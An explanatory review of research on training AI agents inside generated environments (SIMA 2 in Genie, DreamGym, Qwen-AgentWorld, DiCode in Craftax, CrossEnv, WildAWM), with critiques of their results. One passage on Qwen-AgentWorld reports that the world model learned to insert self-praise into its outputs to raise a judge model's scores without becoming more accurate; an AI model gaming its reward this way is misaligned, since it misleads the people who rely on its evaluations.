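Before SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3, the researchers placed it in a range of generated streets and landscapes. It had learned to act only in games and simulators, but it could often find its way to a particular point of interest. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes the agent as able to orient itself and take sensible actions toward goals in these worlds. The researchers supported this qualitative finding with examples instead of success rates.

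The researchers then divided their Genie 3 worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved navigation. In one training task, SIMA 2 had to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and in one test task it had to reach a red mushroom. The agent attempted the urban tasks, Gemini scored the videos, and the agent trained on the results. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most natural tasks, which it had not practised.

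This transfer is more interesting than what IMAC showed, because a forest looks very different from a sweet shop. The setting also suited generated tasks, because SIMA 2 had not acted in photorealistic streets before, but Genie 3's training data probably covered them well.

It is less clear that the training followed an adaptive curriculum. The SIMA Team wrote that they used the algorithm from the ASKA experiments, but for Genie 3 they listed only generating attempts, scoring them and training on them, with no mention of the task setter. They also described the tasks as a set they had divided in advance. The experiment may therefore have been closer to the fixed list in ASKA than to the version in which Gemini chose new tasks as the agent improved.

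### What the higher scores could mean

The SIMA Team reports no human scores for the Genie 3 runs, although five people independently judged each video for some tasks in six of the commercial games. The evidence of improvement in Genie 3 is that Gemini gave the later videos higher scores. People's preferences between recordings of games shaped the rubric, so its agreement with human judgement in photorealistic generated scenes is uncertain.

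An average gain of 25 points is not enough to tell whether an agent has learned a new ability or improved at something it could already do. An agent that goes from 30 to 55 has started to succeed at a task it used to fail, while one that goes from 60 to 85 was already succeeding and may only have learned to take a straighter path.

The agent, the task setter and the reward model also come from the Gemini family, so they may share blind spots. Suppose Gemini tends to mistake a certain red flower for a mushroom. When asked to find a mushroom, SIMA 2 walks up to the flower, the reward model gives it 80, and training makes the mistake more likely. The score goes up, and nothing in the loop reveals the problem. It is unknown whether this happened in the Genie 3 runs. Human ratings of even a small sample of the videos, or a reward model from another developer, would have helped to find out.

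Even if the scores are accurate, the gains in natural scenes have more than one possible explanation. SIMA 2 may have become better at finding its way in photorealistic places, as the researchers hoped. It may also have become used to Genie 3. It had never trained in this world model before and had to learn, for example, how far the view turns for a given mouse movement, which would help as much in a forest as in a street. Testing the improved agent in a different kind of photorealistic simulator could have separated the two explanations, but the researchers reported no such test. The result shows transfer between types of scene within one world model, but not whether the skill carries over to other simulators or to a robot.

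Searching for things may also be easier in a generated world than in a real one. In ASKA, the rain collector has a fixed position whether or not the agent is looking at it. In Genie 3, an object has no position until the model generates it, based partly on the description of the world. If the description mentions red mushrooms, an agent that wanders in any direction might soon come across one. It would get a high score without learning to search. This problem does not affect tasks in which the target is visible from the start.

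The emphasis on navigation also limits the result. In the team's evaluation on games, SIMA 2 had the most room for improvement in resource gathering and combat. These involve handling objects or reacting to other characters, but Genie 3 restricts what an agent can do and has trouble simulating several agents together. At that stage, ASKA was the better place to practise these skills.

The SIMA Team called this a first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general-purpose world model. Earlier agents such as DIAMOND's also learned inside world models, but each of those models imitated a single game. This description fits the evidence much better than the team's broader claim that Genie had achieved the universal world model Clune proposed in 2019 as a way to generate any learning environment. The broader claim is too strong because Genie has a narrow range of actions and a limit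 of a few minutes.

### SIMA and Genie 4

Google DeepMind has not reported SIMA results with Genie 4. Its Genie 4 page mentions SIMA only under future applications, as an example of an agent that could learn new skills in generated worlds. If the researchers repeat the SIMA 2 experiment in Genie 4, Gemini will help run the world as well as set the tasks, carry them out and score them, which would make an independent check on the results even more useful.

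The page does include an experiment with robots. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models, writes a detailed plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. Google DeepMind says this opens up an "infinite playground for robotics simulations". However, the captions complicate testing because they remove the separation that Parker-Holder and Fruchter kept in Genie 3. If a caption describes the arm picking up a tube, Genie 4 may show the arm succeeding even when the robot's movements would have knocked the tube over. Google DeepMind gives no results for a robot policy trained or tested this way.

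Other agents from the company have made progress on long tasks, a weakness of SIMA 2, in a hand-built game. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the goal of defeating the dragon at the end of the game. The agents controlled their characters by writing 2,783 programs, and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. Genie 4 currently supports one minute of coherent world, and would have to support about 1,600 times that to host a run of this length.

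## DreamGym and Qwen-AgentWorld: language models that imitate websites and software

An agent that shops online or works at a command line observes mostly text, so a language model can generate its practice environment. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way with a system called DreamGym. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) followed with a much larger model that imitates seven kinds of software. Both groups tested their agents outside the imitated environments.

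### How a language model stands in for a website

Suppose an agent has to buy a blue cotton shirt for under $30. The current state is a list of what is on the page: a search box, ten products and their prices. The agent clicks on the third product. A language model, used in place of the shop's server, receives the list, the click, the instruction and the earlier steps. It reasons in writing that the click should open the product's page, with a choice of sizes, and that the purchase is not yet complete. It then writes the new page as another list, with a reward of 0. If the agent goes on to buy a suitable shirt, the model writes a reward of 1.

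Real websites are hard to train agents on because some actions, such as deleting an item, are irreversible, and many sites have no reliable way to reset. Chen and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on WebArena, a set of working websites that researchers host themselves. Despite a lot of engineering, they could run only four sessions at once and had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks. A language model that imitates a website can be reset by clearing its text.

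DreamGym argues that practice doesn't have to be perfectly realistic, as long as the experience is varied and informative and the agent's actions have sensible consequences. It therefore generates a clean list of a page's elements instead of the page's raw code.

### DreamGym's experience model and replay buffer

DreamGym's world model, which Chen and colleagues call the experience model, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on recorded steps from the original environments. A stronger language model first added an explanation to each step of why the action led to the next state. The experience model then learned to minimise

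$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(R^*_t \mid s_t, a_t, H_t, D_k) - \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, R^*_t, H_t, D_k)\right]$$

Here R* is the explanation, H is the history, and D is a set of k similar past steps. The first term trains the model to write the explanation, and the second trains it to predict the next state given the explanation.

The similar steps come from a replay buffer, which stores examples for the world model to use, unlike the buffer in Prioritized Level Replay. It starts with recorded steps from the original environment, and the program adds synthetic ones as the agent practises. Before each prediction, the program retrieves the steps that most resemble the current state and action. The recorded steps show how the site really behaved, while the synthetic ones keep the buffer close to what the agent is doing now. Hallucinated pages can also enter the buffer and cause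 errors in later predictions, but the buffer seems to help overall. Without it, the agents' success rate fell from 63.9 to 59.2 per cent in a simulated shop and from 13.3 to 9.7 per cent on WebArena. Removing the written reasoning lowered the rates more, to 55.8 and 7.3 per cent.

### Choosing tasks by reward entropy

The experience model also writes new tasks, as variations on existing ones. To decide which tasks to vary, DreamGym looks at n attempts at each task τ and calculates

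$$V_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r^i - \bar{r})^2$$

where r is the reward for an attempt and r̄ the average. Chen and colleagues call this reward entropy, though the formula is the variance. With pass-or-fail scoring, every reward is 0 or 1 and equals its own square. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average reward and the average squared reward are therefore both p. The variance is the second minus the square of the first, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). It is highest at p = 0.5.

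| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts all end the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% |

The last column shows why medium difficulty is useful. Under the advantage formula that Sharma and colleagues used for their robot, the policy learns nothing from a group of identical results. At a success rate of 5 or 95 per cent, this would happen in about two-thirds of groups of eight. True entropy would rank the tasks in the same order, since it also peaks at 50 per cent and falls equally on both sides.

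The rule takes little compute because it needs no second agent to estimate the best achievable score. But it gives the same value to a task the agent nearly always fails and one it nearly always completes, although the agent has far more to gain from the first. Regret would be higher for the first task if both were solvable.

Chen and colleagues treat a mixture of successes and failures as a sign that a task is feasible yet challenging. This inference would be safe if the rewards came from the original environment, but in DreamGym they come from the experience model. If, in half of the attempts, the model generates a product that no shop sells, an impossible task gets the highest value. A task also keeps a high value if the model randomly sets whether a shirt is in stock, because the success rate then stays near one half however skilled the agent becomes. In addition, the rule scores the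 task that DreamGym starts from, and a variation on a feasible task may be infeasible. A cap on the share of synthetic tasks in each round limits the effect of these errors.

### Results with and without real practice

The researchers used three benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, and WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on the WebArena sites. They trained three small language models as agents with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO compares attempts within a group, while PPO uses a learned value estimate. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three agents. A real step is one action and its result in the benchmark's own software.

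| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded runs | 20,000 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 6.3 |
| GRPO in the benchmark | 80,000 | 64.4 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
| GRPO in DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 11.7 |
| GRPO in DreamGym, then the benchmark | 5,000 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 11.6 |
| PPO in the benchmark | 80,000 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 6.3 |
| PPO in DreamGym only | 0 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 11.8 |
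| PPO in DreamGym, then the benchmark | 5,000 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 12.7 |

Agents trained only in DreamGym came close to agents trained on the benchmark itself on WebShop. On ALFWorld they were more than 5 points behind, and no better than agents trained to imitate recorded runs. Chen and colleagues describe the results on both benchmarks as on par with training on the benchmarks themselves, which overstates the ALFWorld result.

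DreamGym nearly doubled the success rate on WebArena-Lite, but its agents still completed only 9.1 to 14.5 per cent of tasks, according to the paper's results table. The paper's text gives success rates above 30 per cent. That figure fits the relative improvement, since every DreamGym-only score is at least 37 per cent higher than the best baseline for the same agent. However, the baseline was weak because of the shortage of servers, because some runs in the real environment failed to execute, and because WebArena's checker misjudged some tasks.

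Agents that went on to train on the real benchmark for 5,000 steps did best on WebShop, beating agents trained for 80,000 real steps by 8 points under GRPO and 4 under PPO. On ALFWorld, the advantage was 2 points or less under PPO and slightly more under GRPO. On WebArena-Lite, the extra real training added little or nothing.

The zeros in the table exclude the recordings used to train the experience model. Chen and colleagues used 3,600 recorded runs for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps per run, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps for each benchmark. Many of these recordings already existed, but the method still needs real experience, though it can work with less. On WebShop, success rates passed 50 per cent with an experience model trained on only 10,000 steps.

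Some of the skill carried over to other environments. Agents trained on simulated WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than agents trained to copy recorded WebArena runs, and the same held in the other direction. Performance dropped sharply when agents moved from websites to ALFWorld's household chores.

Without the task generator, the success rate fell from 63.9 to 57.3 per cent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 7.3 per cent on WebArena-Lite. The second drop is ten tasks out of 165, so chance may account for part of it. On WebShop, agents without new tasks improved at first and then levelled off. The generated tasks seem to have helped, but this comparison doesn't show whether the entropy rule did, because it removes the rule and the new tasks together. Generating variations of randomly chosen tasks instead would have isolated the rule's effect, much as IMAC's comparison with random episodes did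 for its curriculum.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much an agent improves in the real environment. It is the gain in the imitation, minus a penalty for large policy updates, minus

$$2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right)$$

where ε_R and ε_P are the experience model's worst errors in reward and in next-state probabilities, and R_max is the largest reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1, perfect rewards and a worst-case state error of only 1 per cent, this term is 3.6. A whole episode in DreamGym pays at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case. The evidence for DreamGym is therefore its benchmark scores.

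### Qwen-AgentWorld: one model for seven kinds of software

Chen and colleagues trained DreamGym's experience model separately for each benchmark. Zuo and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, built Qwen-AgentWorld as a single world model for web search, command lines, programming, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers and calls to outside tools such as databases. For phones, browsers and desktops, the model reads and writes text descriptions of the elements on the screen.

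Qwen-AgentWorld was trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions, in three stages. It first learned to predict the recorded responses, and also trained on texts about subjects such as law and medicine, because imitating a hospital's records system, for example, takes medical knowledge. It then learned from 7,094 examples to reason before each prediction. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate predictions, with 90 per cent of the weight on a language model's judgement and 10 per cent on checks by programs. During this stage, the model learned to add praise for itself to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The researchers gave the judge stricter instructions, and praise could not affect the part of the reward that came from the program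 checks.

Qwen-AgentWorld tests its world model's predictions on 2,170 steps from recordings of AI agents using real software. The model is given the history and the agent's next action, and predicts the software's response. GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real response on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The result of a calculation has to match exactly, but a process ID only has to look valid, since no model could predict it.

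The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the same model without this training and 58.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five criteria, and web search was the hardest domain, with no model scoring above 37.8. In a separate test that relied mainly on program checks, Qwen-AgentWorld scored 67.1 per cent. The paper's text ranks it second, but its table puts it fourth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. The training lowered its accuracy on search in that test from 63.5 to 59.0 per cent.

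### Agents trained in Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo and colleagues used the world model to train agents, then tested them on benchmarks outside it. The table shows results for agents with 35 billion parameters.

| Practice in the world model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated office and computer tasks | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| The same | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Tool use, without control instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
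| The same | MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Tool use, with control instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| The same | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Search in fictional worlds | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |

The researchers built the 4,000 tasks from a small number of real recordings. They took the starting state and the user's request from each recording, then varied the files and accounts, reworded the request and changed its difficulty. The world model had not been trained on this kind of task. When the researchers replaced it with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose language model, the agent gained only 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and nothing on QwenClawBench, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

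In tool use, the benefit of simulated practice can depend on the instructions and information given to the world model. Ordinary simulated practice slightly lowered the score on Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 applications. The researchers then instructed the world model to cause occasional errors, return incomplete results or split an answer over several pages, and scores rose on both Tool Decathlon and a second test. They attribute the earlier failure to the simulator having too little information about the environment it was imitating. The set-up with the new instructions also included a summary of hidden details, such as database contents and permissions, so better information may have contributed as much to the gains as harder tasks did.

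For search, Qwen-AgentWorld used 1,000 generated fictional worlds, each with a database of invented facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist. An agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, and it is unlikely to mistake the invented facts for real ones later. The world model also kept complete answers out of the search results, so the agent had to open the pages.

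On WideSearch, where an agent fills in tables with information from the web, the agent trained in fictional worlds scored 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine scored 45.6 over the same 60 training steps. The first agent learned to open more pages per task (4.0 instead of 2.5), while the second opened fewer (1.5) because real search results often contained enough information. The simulated search engine was probably better practice because it was less helpful than a real one. However, the comparison covers only 60 steps, and the two agents must have practised on different questions, since a live search engine can't find invented facts.

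Learning to predict what software would do also made a model a better agent. After reinforcement learning on single predictions, with no tool use, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a message before the server looked up where to send it, and fixed the right setting. The model without this training got the order wrong and ran out of time.

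### The case for practising in a world model first

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) argues for this kind of training in any field where real attempts are slow or expensive. Agents would practise mostly in a world model and use the real world sparingly, to check results and to collect data that should improve both the agent and the world model. AI has surpassed people in games and done extremely well in mathematics and programming contests, where attempts are quick and cheap, but a machine-learning experiment can take days and a laboratory experiment months. Yang includes the distribution of tasks in the definition of a world model and calls such a model "a generator of curriculum".

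Slow feedback can also make learning unstable or stall it, because other results may change the policy many times before a given result arrives. If each of 100 updates makes an action 2 per cent more likely, the action ends up about seven times as likely as when the agent tried it. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO assume that this ratio is close to one. A world model can return the result before the policy has changed much.

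DreamGym's WebShop results fit the proposal well, since a little real practice after a lot of synthetic practice beat 80,000 steps of real practice. The search agent that did better without a live search engine also fits it well. But Qwen-AgentWorld's tool-use experiment shows that training in a world model can be useless or slightly harmful if the model lacks information about the environment.

The experiments also don't test the most ambitious parts of the proposal. WebShop and ALFWorld are simulations and fairly easy to run, whereas Yang's argument is strongest for laboratories and other places where each attempt is slow. Chen and colleagues used their 5,000 real steps to train the agent and don't describe using them to correct the experience model, so they haven't shown the cycle in which real data improves both.

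These experiments involve no physical tasks, so they can't support Yang's claim that learned world models are the only scalable way to connect digital reasoning with physical reality. For software, environments can also run as real code, though Yang warns that a complex site's logic is hard to reproduce without its source code. A simulation can also look identical to the real application while only approximating what happens behind the screen, such as payment processing.

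### Databases, clocks and search results

A payment may change an account balance, a transaction log and an order's status at once. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can keep track of such changes. They gave seven leading models the complete stored data, a request to a software tool and the tool's source code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The models answered without extended reasoning.

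The models were almost always right when the data should have stayed the same, but when three to six values should have changed, they got the new data entirely right only 8.5 to 17.5 per cent of the time. With exactly five changes, no model exceeded 4 per cent. When an update to three or more values was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply at least half the time, so an agent could receive confirmation of a payment that never reached the simulated account.

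These scores probably exaggerate the harm to training, because a single wrong value counts as failure and some values, such as the time when the code runs, can't be predicted. A wrong timestamp may not matter to an agent. But when there were five or more changes, many models predicted none, which is a much more serious error.

Search results pose a different problem, because the model would have to know the contents of a catalogue it has never seen in full. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents complete tasks inside language models trained to imitate an environment, then replayed the same actions in the original. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96 per cent as often as actions the agents had chosen in the original game. In WebShop, the figure was 67 per cent with one world model and 76 per cent with another. They attribute the lower WebShop figures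 mainly to the variety of search results. Yet WebShop is where DreamGym's agents came closest to matching agents that had practised in the original environment. The two studies used different world models, but the contrast suggests that an agent can learn to shop from invented products, as long as the simulated shop works in roughly the right way.

Errors about how an environment works can do much more damage. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, repeated the replay test with a language model that imitated ALFWorld from a prompt alone. The agent succeeded in 97 per cent of tasks inside the imitation, but only 3 per cent of its action sequences worked in the real game. In one case, the agent used the command "put" to place a box of tissues. ALFWorld doesn't accept that command, but the imitation did, so the agent took every later step as if the box had been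 moved. Most of the game's tasks involve putting something somewhere, so wrongly accepting this one command might explain much of the drop in success.

The researchers then gave the model notes from 40 recorded games, stored the state of the world outside the model, and used a program to check each change to it. The "put" command now had no effect, so the agent asked for help and found the correct command, "move". Success inside the imitation fell to 88 per cent, but 85 per cent of the action sequences worked in the real game. In SciWorld, a text game of science experiments, the same changes raised the share that worked in the real game only from 45 to 60 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for an agent that played the real game.

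Replay is a harsh test because the agent can't react when a command fails. An agent trained in the faulty imitation might recover quickly in the real game once it saw that "put" did nothing. Long and colleagues leave training agents in their simulator to future work.

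## Worlds written as code: Dreaming in Code and checkable software environments

A language model can write a whole environment as a program instead of imitating a game like ALFWorld one reply at a time. The program then runs without the model. Researchers have used this approach for game levels and, in 2026, for simulated computers with websites, databases and files. A program applies its rules consistently, but a task can still be invalid if its goal doesn't match the instruction or its checks pass a wrong result.

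In 2024, Faldor, Clune and colleagues presented OMNI-EPIC, an early system of this kind in which language models wrote environments as programs, guided by a model of what people find interesting. A general-purpose programming language can express any environment that a computer can simulate, so OMNI-EPIC comes much closer than POET, with its few terrain settings, to the generator Clune called for in 2019. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) point out that OMNI-EPIC treated its environments as separate challenges and did not try to build up the skills for one long and difficult game. Their method, Dreaming in Code (DiCode), tries to build up those skills.

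### Writing levels for Craftax

The game is Craftax, a hand-built survival game with nine floors. The player gathers wood, stone and ore, makes tools and armour, and has to eat, drink and sleep while monsters attack. Its 67 achievements are worth 1 to 8 points each, for a total of 226, and the most valuable are on the deepest floors. Agents in games like this tend to improve quickly and then stop improving.

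DiCode keeps an archive of levels, with the agent's latest success rate on each. To make a new level, it picks a parent that the agent completes at least half the time. The parent must have no offspring yet, or only offspring that the agent completes less than a quarter of the time, which stops the search from repeatedly extending a single successful branch. Among eligible parents, DiCode favours those with a high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, a measure that DreamGym also uses. A language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, receives the parent's description, the agent's results on it, and the agent's success rate on every achievement in the unmodified game. The model describes a new level in words and then writes it as a Python program.

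The program can place blocks, monsters and equipment, and it sets a goal made up of Craftax achievements. It can also change 12 settings in the game's rules, such as how much damage monsters do. Craftax's own engine then runs the level, so the language model can't invent a mechanic that the engine lacks. Mitsides and colleagues accept this limit because it also prevents the model from hallucinating the physics.

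About 40 per cent of the programs crash or fail to compile, and a short trial run removes them. The agent then practises on a mixture of new levels, old levels and the unmodified game, which always gets at least a fifth of the practice. Completing a level's goal ends the episode and pays a bonus of at least twice the agent's current average score in the unmodified game. Without this bonus, the agent would collect easy rewards such as food and ignore the goal. The language model could then not distinguish levels that were too hard from levels whose goal the agent had not pursued.

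### Three generated levels

In level 112, the agent has to make iron armour and go down to the dungeon. It starts with iron, coal and a stone pickaxe, next to a crafting table and a furnace, and monsters are rarer than usual. The agent did well on this level, so the language model wrote level 143 as its offspring. Level 143 has the same aim, but the agent has to find the coal and iron and build the crafting table and furnace itself.

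Level 532 came later and prepares the agent for the gnomes on the floor below the dungeon. The agent starts in the dungeon with a stone sword, one piece of iron and one of coal. According to the description, it must make an iron sword before it meets the gnomes, who are close to the ladder at the centre of the map. But the program's success check only requires the agent to enter the gnomes' floor and defeat a gnome warrior, so a stone sword is enough. The program also places the gnomes around the centre of the map without placing a ladder there. The world generator picks ladder positions at random, so the agent may arrive far from the gnomes.

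A trial run can't catch faults like these, because the program runs without errors. They probably did little harm here, since other gnomes appear on that floor and defeating one is a real Craftax achievement. A worse mistake of the same kind could make a level impossible. The agent's success rate would then stay at zero, so DiCode would never use the level as a parent. The level would waste some practice but would not shape later ones.

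### Scores on the unmodified game

Mitsides and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion steps and tested them in 1,024 new worlds of the unmodified game. Over eight training runs, DiCode's agents scored 48.55 on average, which is 17 per cent higher than the best alternative's 41.59 but still only about a fifth of the points available. The differences are larger for individual achievements.

| Achievement | DiCode | Best alternative |
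|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the gnomes' floor | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

Ordinary training with no curriculum had the best average score of the alternatives, which included PLR and two other methods that vary or select Craftax's random seeds. A seed determines where the iron is, but the agent still starts with nothing and has to work through the same long sequence of tools before it can survive among the gnomes. A level written as code can start the agent near the end of that sequence.

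The comparison gives both methods the same number of steps but not the same computing time. DiCode took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9 on the same type of graphics card, and DiCode also needed four more cards to run the language model. Compiling new levels took much of the extra time. Ordinary training could have run for about 7 billion steps in 32 hours, but the paper doesn't report a score for a run that long. The agents from ordinary training never defeated a gnome after 2 billion steps, so more steps might not have helped much with that.

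### What the feedback added

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent levels picked at random | 46.44 |
| Levels written by an 80-billion-parameter model | 45.88 |
| Levels written by a 30-billion-parameter model | 44.38 |
| New goals only, with no change to the world or its rules | 42.82 |
| No information about the agent or the parent level | 41.12 |

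In the last row, the same large language model still wrote the levels and had the game's full documentation, but without feedback, training on its levels worked no better than ordinary training. This agrees with IMAC's results, where imagined episodes were of little use until an algorithm selected them. It is also stronger evidence for an adaptive curriculum than DreamGym's comparison, which didn't isolate the choice of tasks. It doesn't show whether the agent's results or the parent level mattered more, because the researchers withheld both at once.

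Picking parents at random lowered the average by only 2 points, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7 to 0.6 per cent, and against archers from 11.2 to 0.1 per cent. The choice of parent apparently matters most for skills that take many intermediate levels to reach.

DiCode shares a weakness with DreamGym. If luck decides a level, p(1 − p) stays high forever, where p is the agent's success rate. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes. On a level decided by luck, it would not change, so the curriculum would drop that level.

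### A task that spans several services

The same approach works for business software. The generated services have real databases, unlike the software that Qwen-AgentWorld imitates in text, so a verifier can check what the agent changed.

In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) generate tasks that each require several services. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel, then reserves a restaurant that suits the arrival time, the hotel's location and the traveller's tastes. The agent calls each service as a tool, without seeing a screen.

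Their pipeline starts from 1,483 descriptions of existing tools and procedures. For each one, a research agent looks up documentation and real data, and another agent builds a database. The pipeline then records what each tool connects. For example, a tool for reserving rooms connects a person to a hotel, and one for finding hotels connects a city to its hotels. Flight bookings also involve people and cities, so the pipeline can link the flight and hotel services through them. It picks a group of connected tools and sets an objective in which the result from one service affects an action in another.

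A coding agent writes any missing tools, and the pipeline tests them. A tool that looks up a booking must return the right booking and leave the database unchanged, while a tool that cancels one must change the right record. The pipeline also has to make the data consistent across services, because it built them separately. A hotel may have one address in the booking service and another in the navigation service, so a correct hotel booking could lead to the wrong restaurant. The pipeline corrects such conflicts and adds missing records, but it leaves out anything the agent is supposed to create, because otherwise part of the task would be complete before the agent started.

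The pipeline then creates a reference solution. It plans a sequence of actions, runs it, and revises the plan or the data until the sequence works. It writes the instruction for the agent only after that, so each task already has a known solution.

The verifier is a set of rules about the tools' outputs and the final databases, all of which must pass. The pipeline checks that the rules reject deliberately bad outcomes, such as a missing booking or a wrong amount. It then resets every service and replays the reference solution, which must produce the same results and pass every rule. Finally, an agent attempts the task five times from the instruction alone, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed. These attempts can expose problems that the replay can't, such as an instruction that leaves out a detail the reference solution relied on.

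### A whole computer and its owner

In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generate the contents of a whole personal computer. An earlier system, Agent World Model, produced single applications for agents that call tools. In the new version, WildAWM, an agent can also click through websites and type commands.

In WildAWM, a coding agent first invents the computer's owner, with a job, contacts and projects that last several days. It then writes a program for each day that adds the messages, orders and files the owner would have produced. WildAWM keeps a day only if two separate runs of its program give the same result. By the last day, a typical computer holds about 170,000 database records and 50 files. Fifteen of the websites are copies of real sites, taken from another project, which give the agents realistic pages with photographs.

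In one task, the owner is fitting a wall of screens in a sports bar and needs to order surge protectors. The agent has to read a chat to confirm that the client has approved the order, then write a script that compares a stock list, a parts list and a PDF of specifications. The two best products have identical specifications, and the instruction asks for the white one with a digital display, so the agent must look at the photographs. It then puts that one in the shopping basket, writes a note and messages a colleague. Four scripts check the comparison file, the basket, the note and the message. No script checks whether the agent read the chat, because the databases don't record reading.

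In place of a reference solution, WildAWM collects six attempts at each task from varied combinations of three open models and six agent programs, and half of the attempts get a hint. At least one attempt must succeed. If all three attempts without a hint succeed, the task is too easy and the generator has to make it harder. Only one attempt at the surge-protector task succeeded, with a hint, so WildAWM kept the task and labelled it hard, whereas CrossEnv's two-of-five rule would have rejected it.

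The other tests concern the verifier. It must return a failing verdict when run before any agent has touched the computer. On each of the six attempts, its verdict must match those of a language model that reads the record of the attempt and an agent that inspects the computer. WildAWM then tells the inspecting agent that the opposite verdict is correct and asks it to investigate again. Language models often change their answers when confidently contradicted, so a task passes only if the agent keeps its original verdict.

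Wang and colleagues measured what each test contributes by generating training data with one test switched off at a time and fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on it. The model's average score on three outside benchmarks and WildAWM's own held-out tasks was 22.3 before training and 31.9 after training on data generated with every test on. Dropping the requirement that the three judges agree lowered the trained model's score to 22.6, almost eliminating the gain, and dropping the test on the original computer lowered it to 24.1.

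The second result is hard to explain. The test on the original computer led to only one revision for every 20 accepted tasks, which seems too few to account for a loss of nearly 8 points. Each version also used separately generated data, so part of the difference may be due to chance. On some benchmarks, the model did better with a test switched off. The result for judge agreement is easier to believe because disagreements led to about one revision per task.

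### Gains on outside benchmarks

Both groups tested their trained models on benchmarks that other researchers had built. The scores are percentages, except for a few tests in the averages that are scored in points out of 100.

| Training | Model size | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildAWM | 35 billion | Average of eight benchmarks | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| WildAWM | 35 billion | WebArena (websites) | 53.5 | 67.3 |
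| WildAWM | 35 billion | OSWorld-Verified (desktop software) | 33.2 | 49.2 |
| WildAWM | 4 billion | Average of eight benchmarks | 21.8 | 30.0 |
| CrossEnv | 8 billion | DeepPlanning (shopping) | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| CrossEnv | 8 billion | VitaBench (deliveries and travel) | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| CrossEnv | 8 billion | Claw-Eval (general assistance) | 14.4 | 23.6 |
| CrossEnv | 8 billion | τ²-bench (customer service) | 11.5 | 12.3 |

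Both WildAWM models improved on all eight benchmarks after training on only 308 generated tasks. They learned from 100 of these tasks by imitating GLM-5.2, a stronger model that averages 63.2 on the same benchmarks, and from the other 208 by reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the larger model reached 48.1, so reinforcement learning in the generated worlds can produce about half of the gain on its own.

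The reward for an attempt at a WildAWM task with N checks is

$$r = \min\left\{1,\; V + \frac{0.1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right\}$$

where v_i is 1 if check i passes and 0 if it fails, and V is 1 only if all of them pass. An attempt with an invalid command gets −1 instead. The partial credit looks negligible, but it matters when every attempt fails. Suppose that a task has four checks and that two of four attempts pass one check each, while the other two pass none. The rewards are 0.025, 0.025, 0 and 0. WildAWM subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both 0.0125, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. All-or-nothing scoring would have given four zeros and taught the model nothing. Without partial credit, the larger model's average fell from 53.4 to 51.2.

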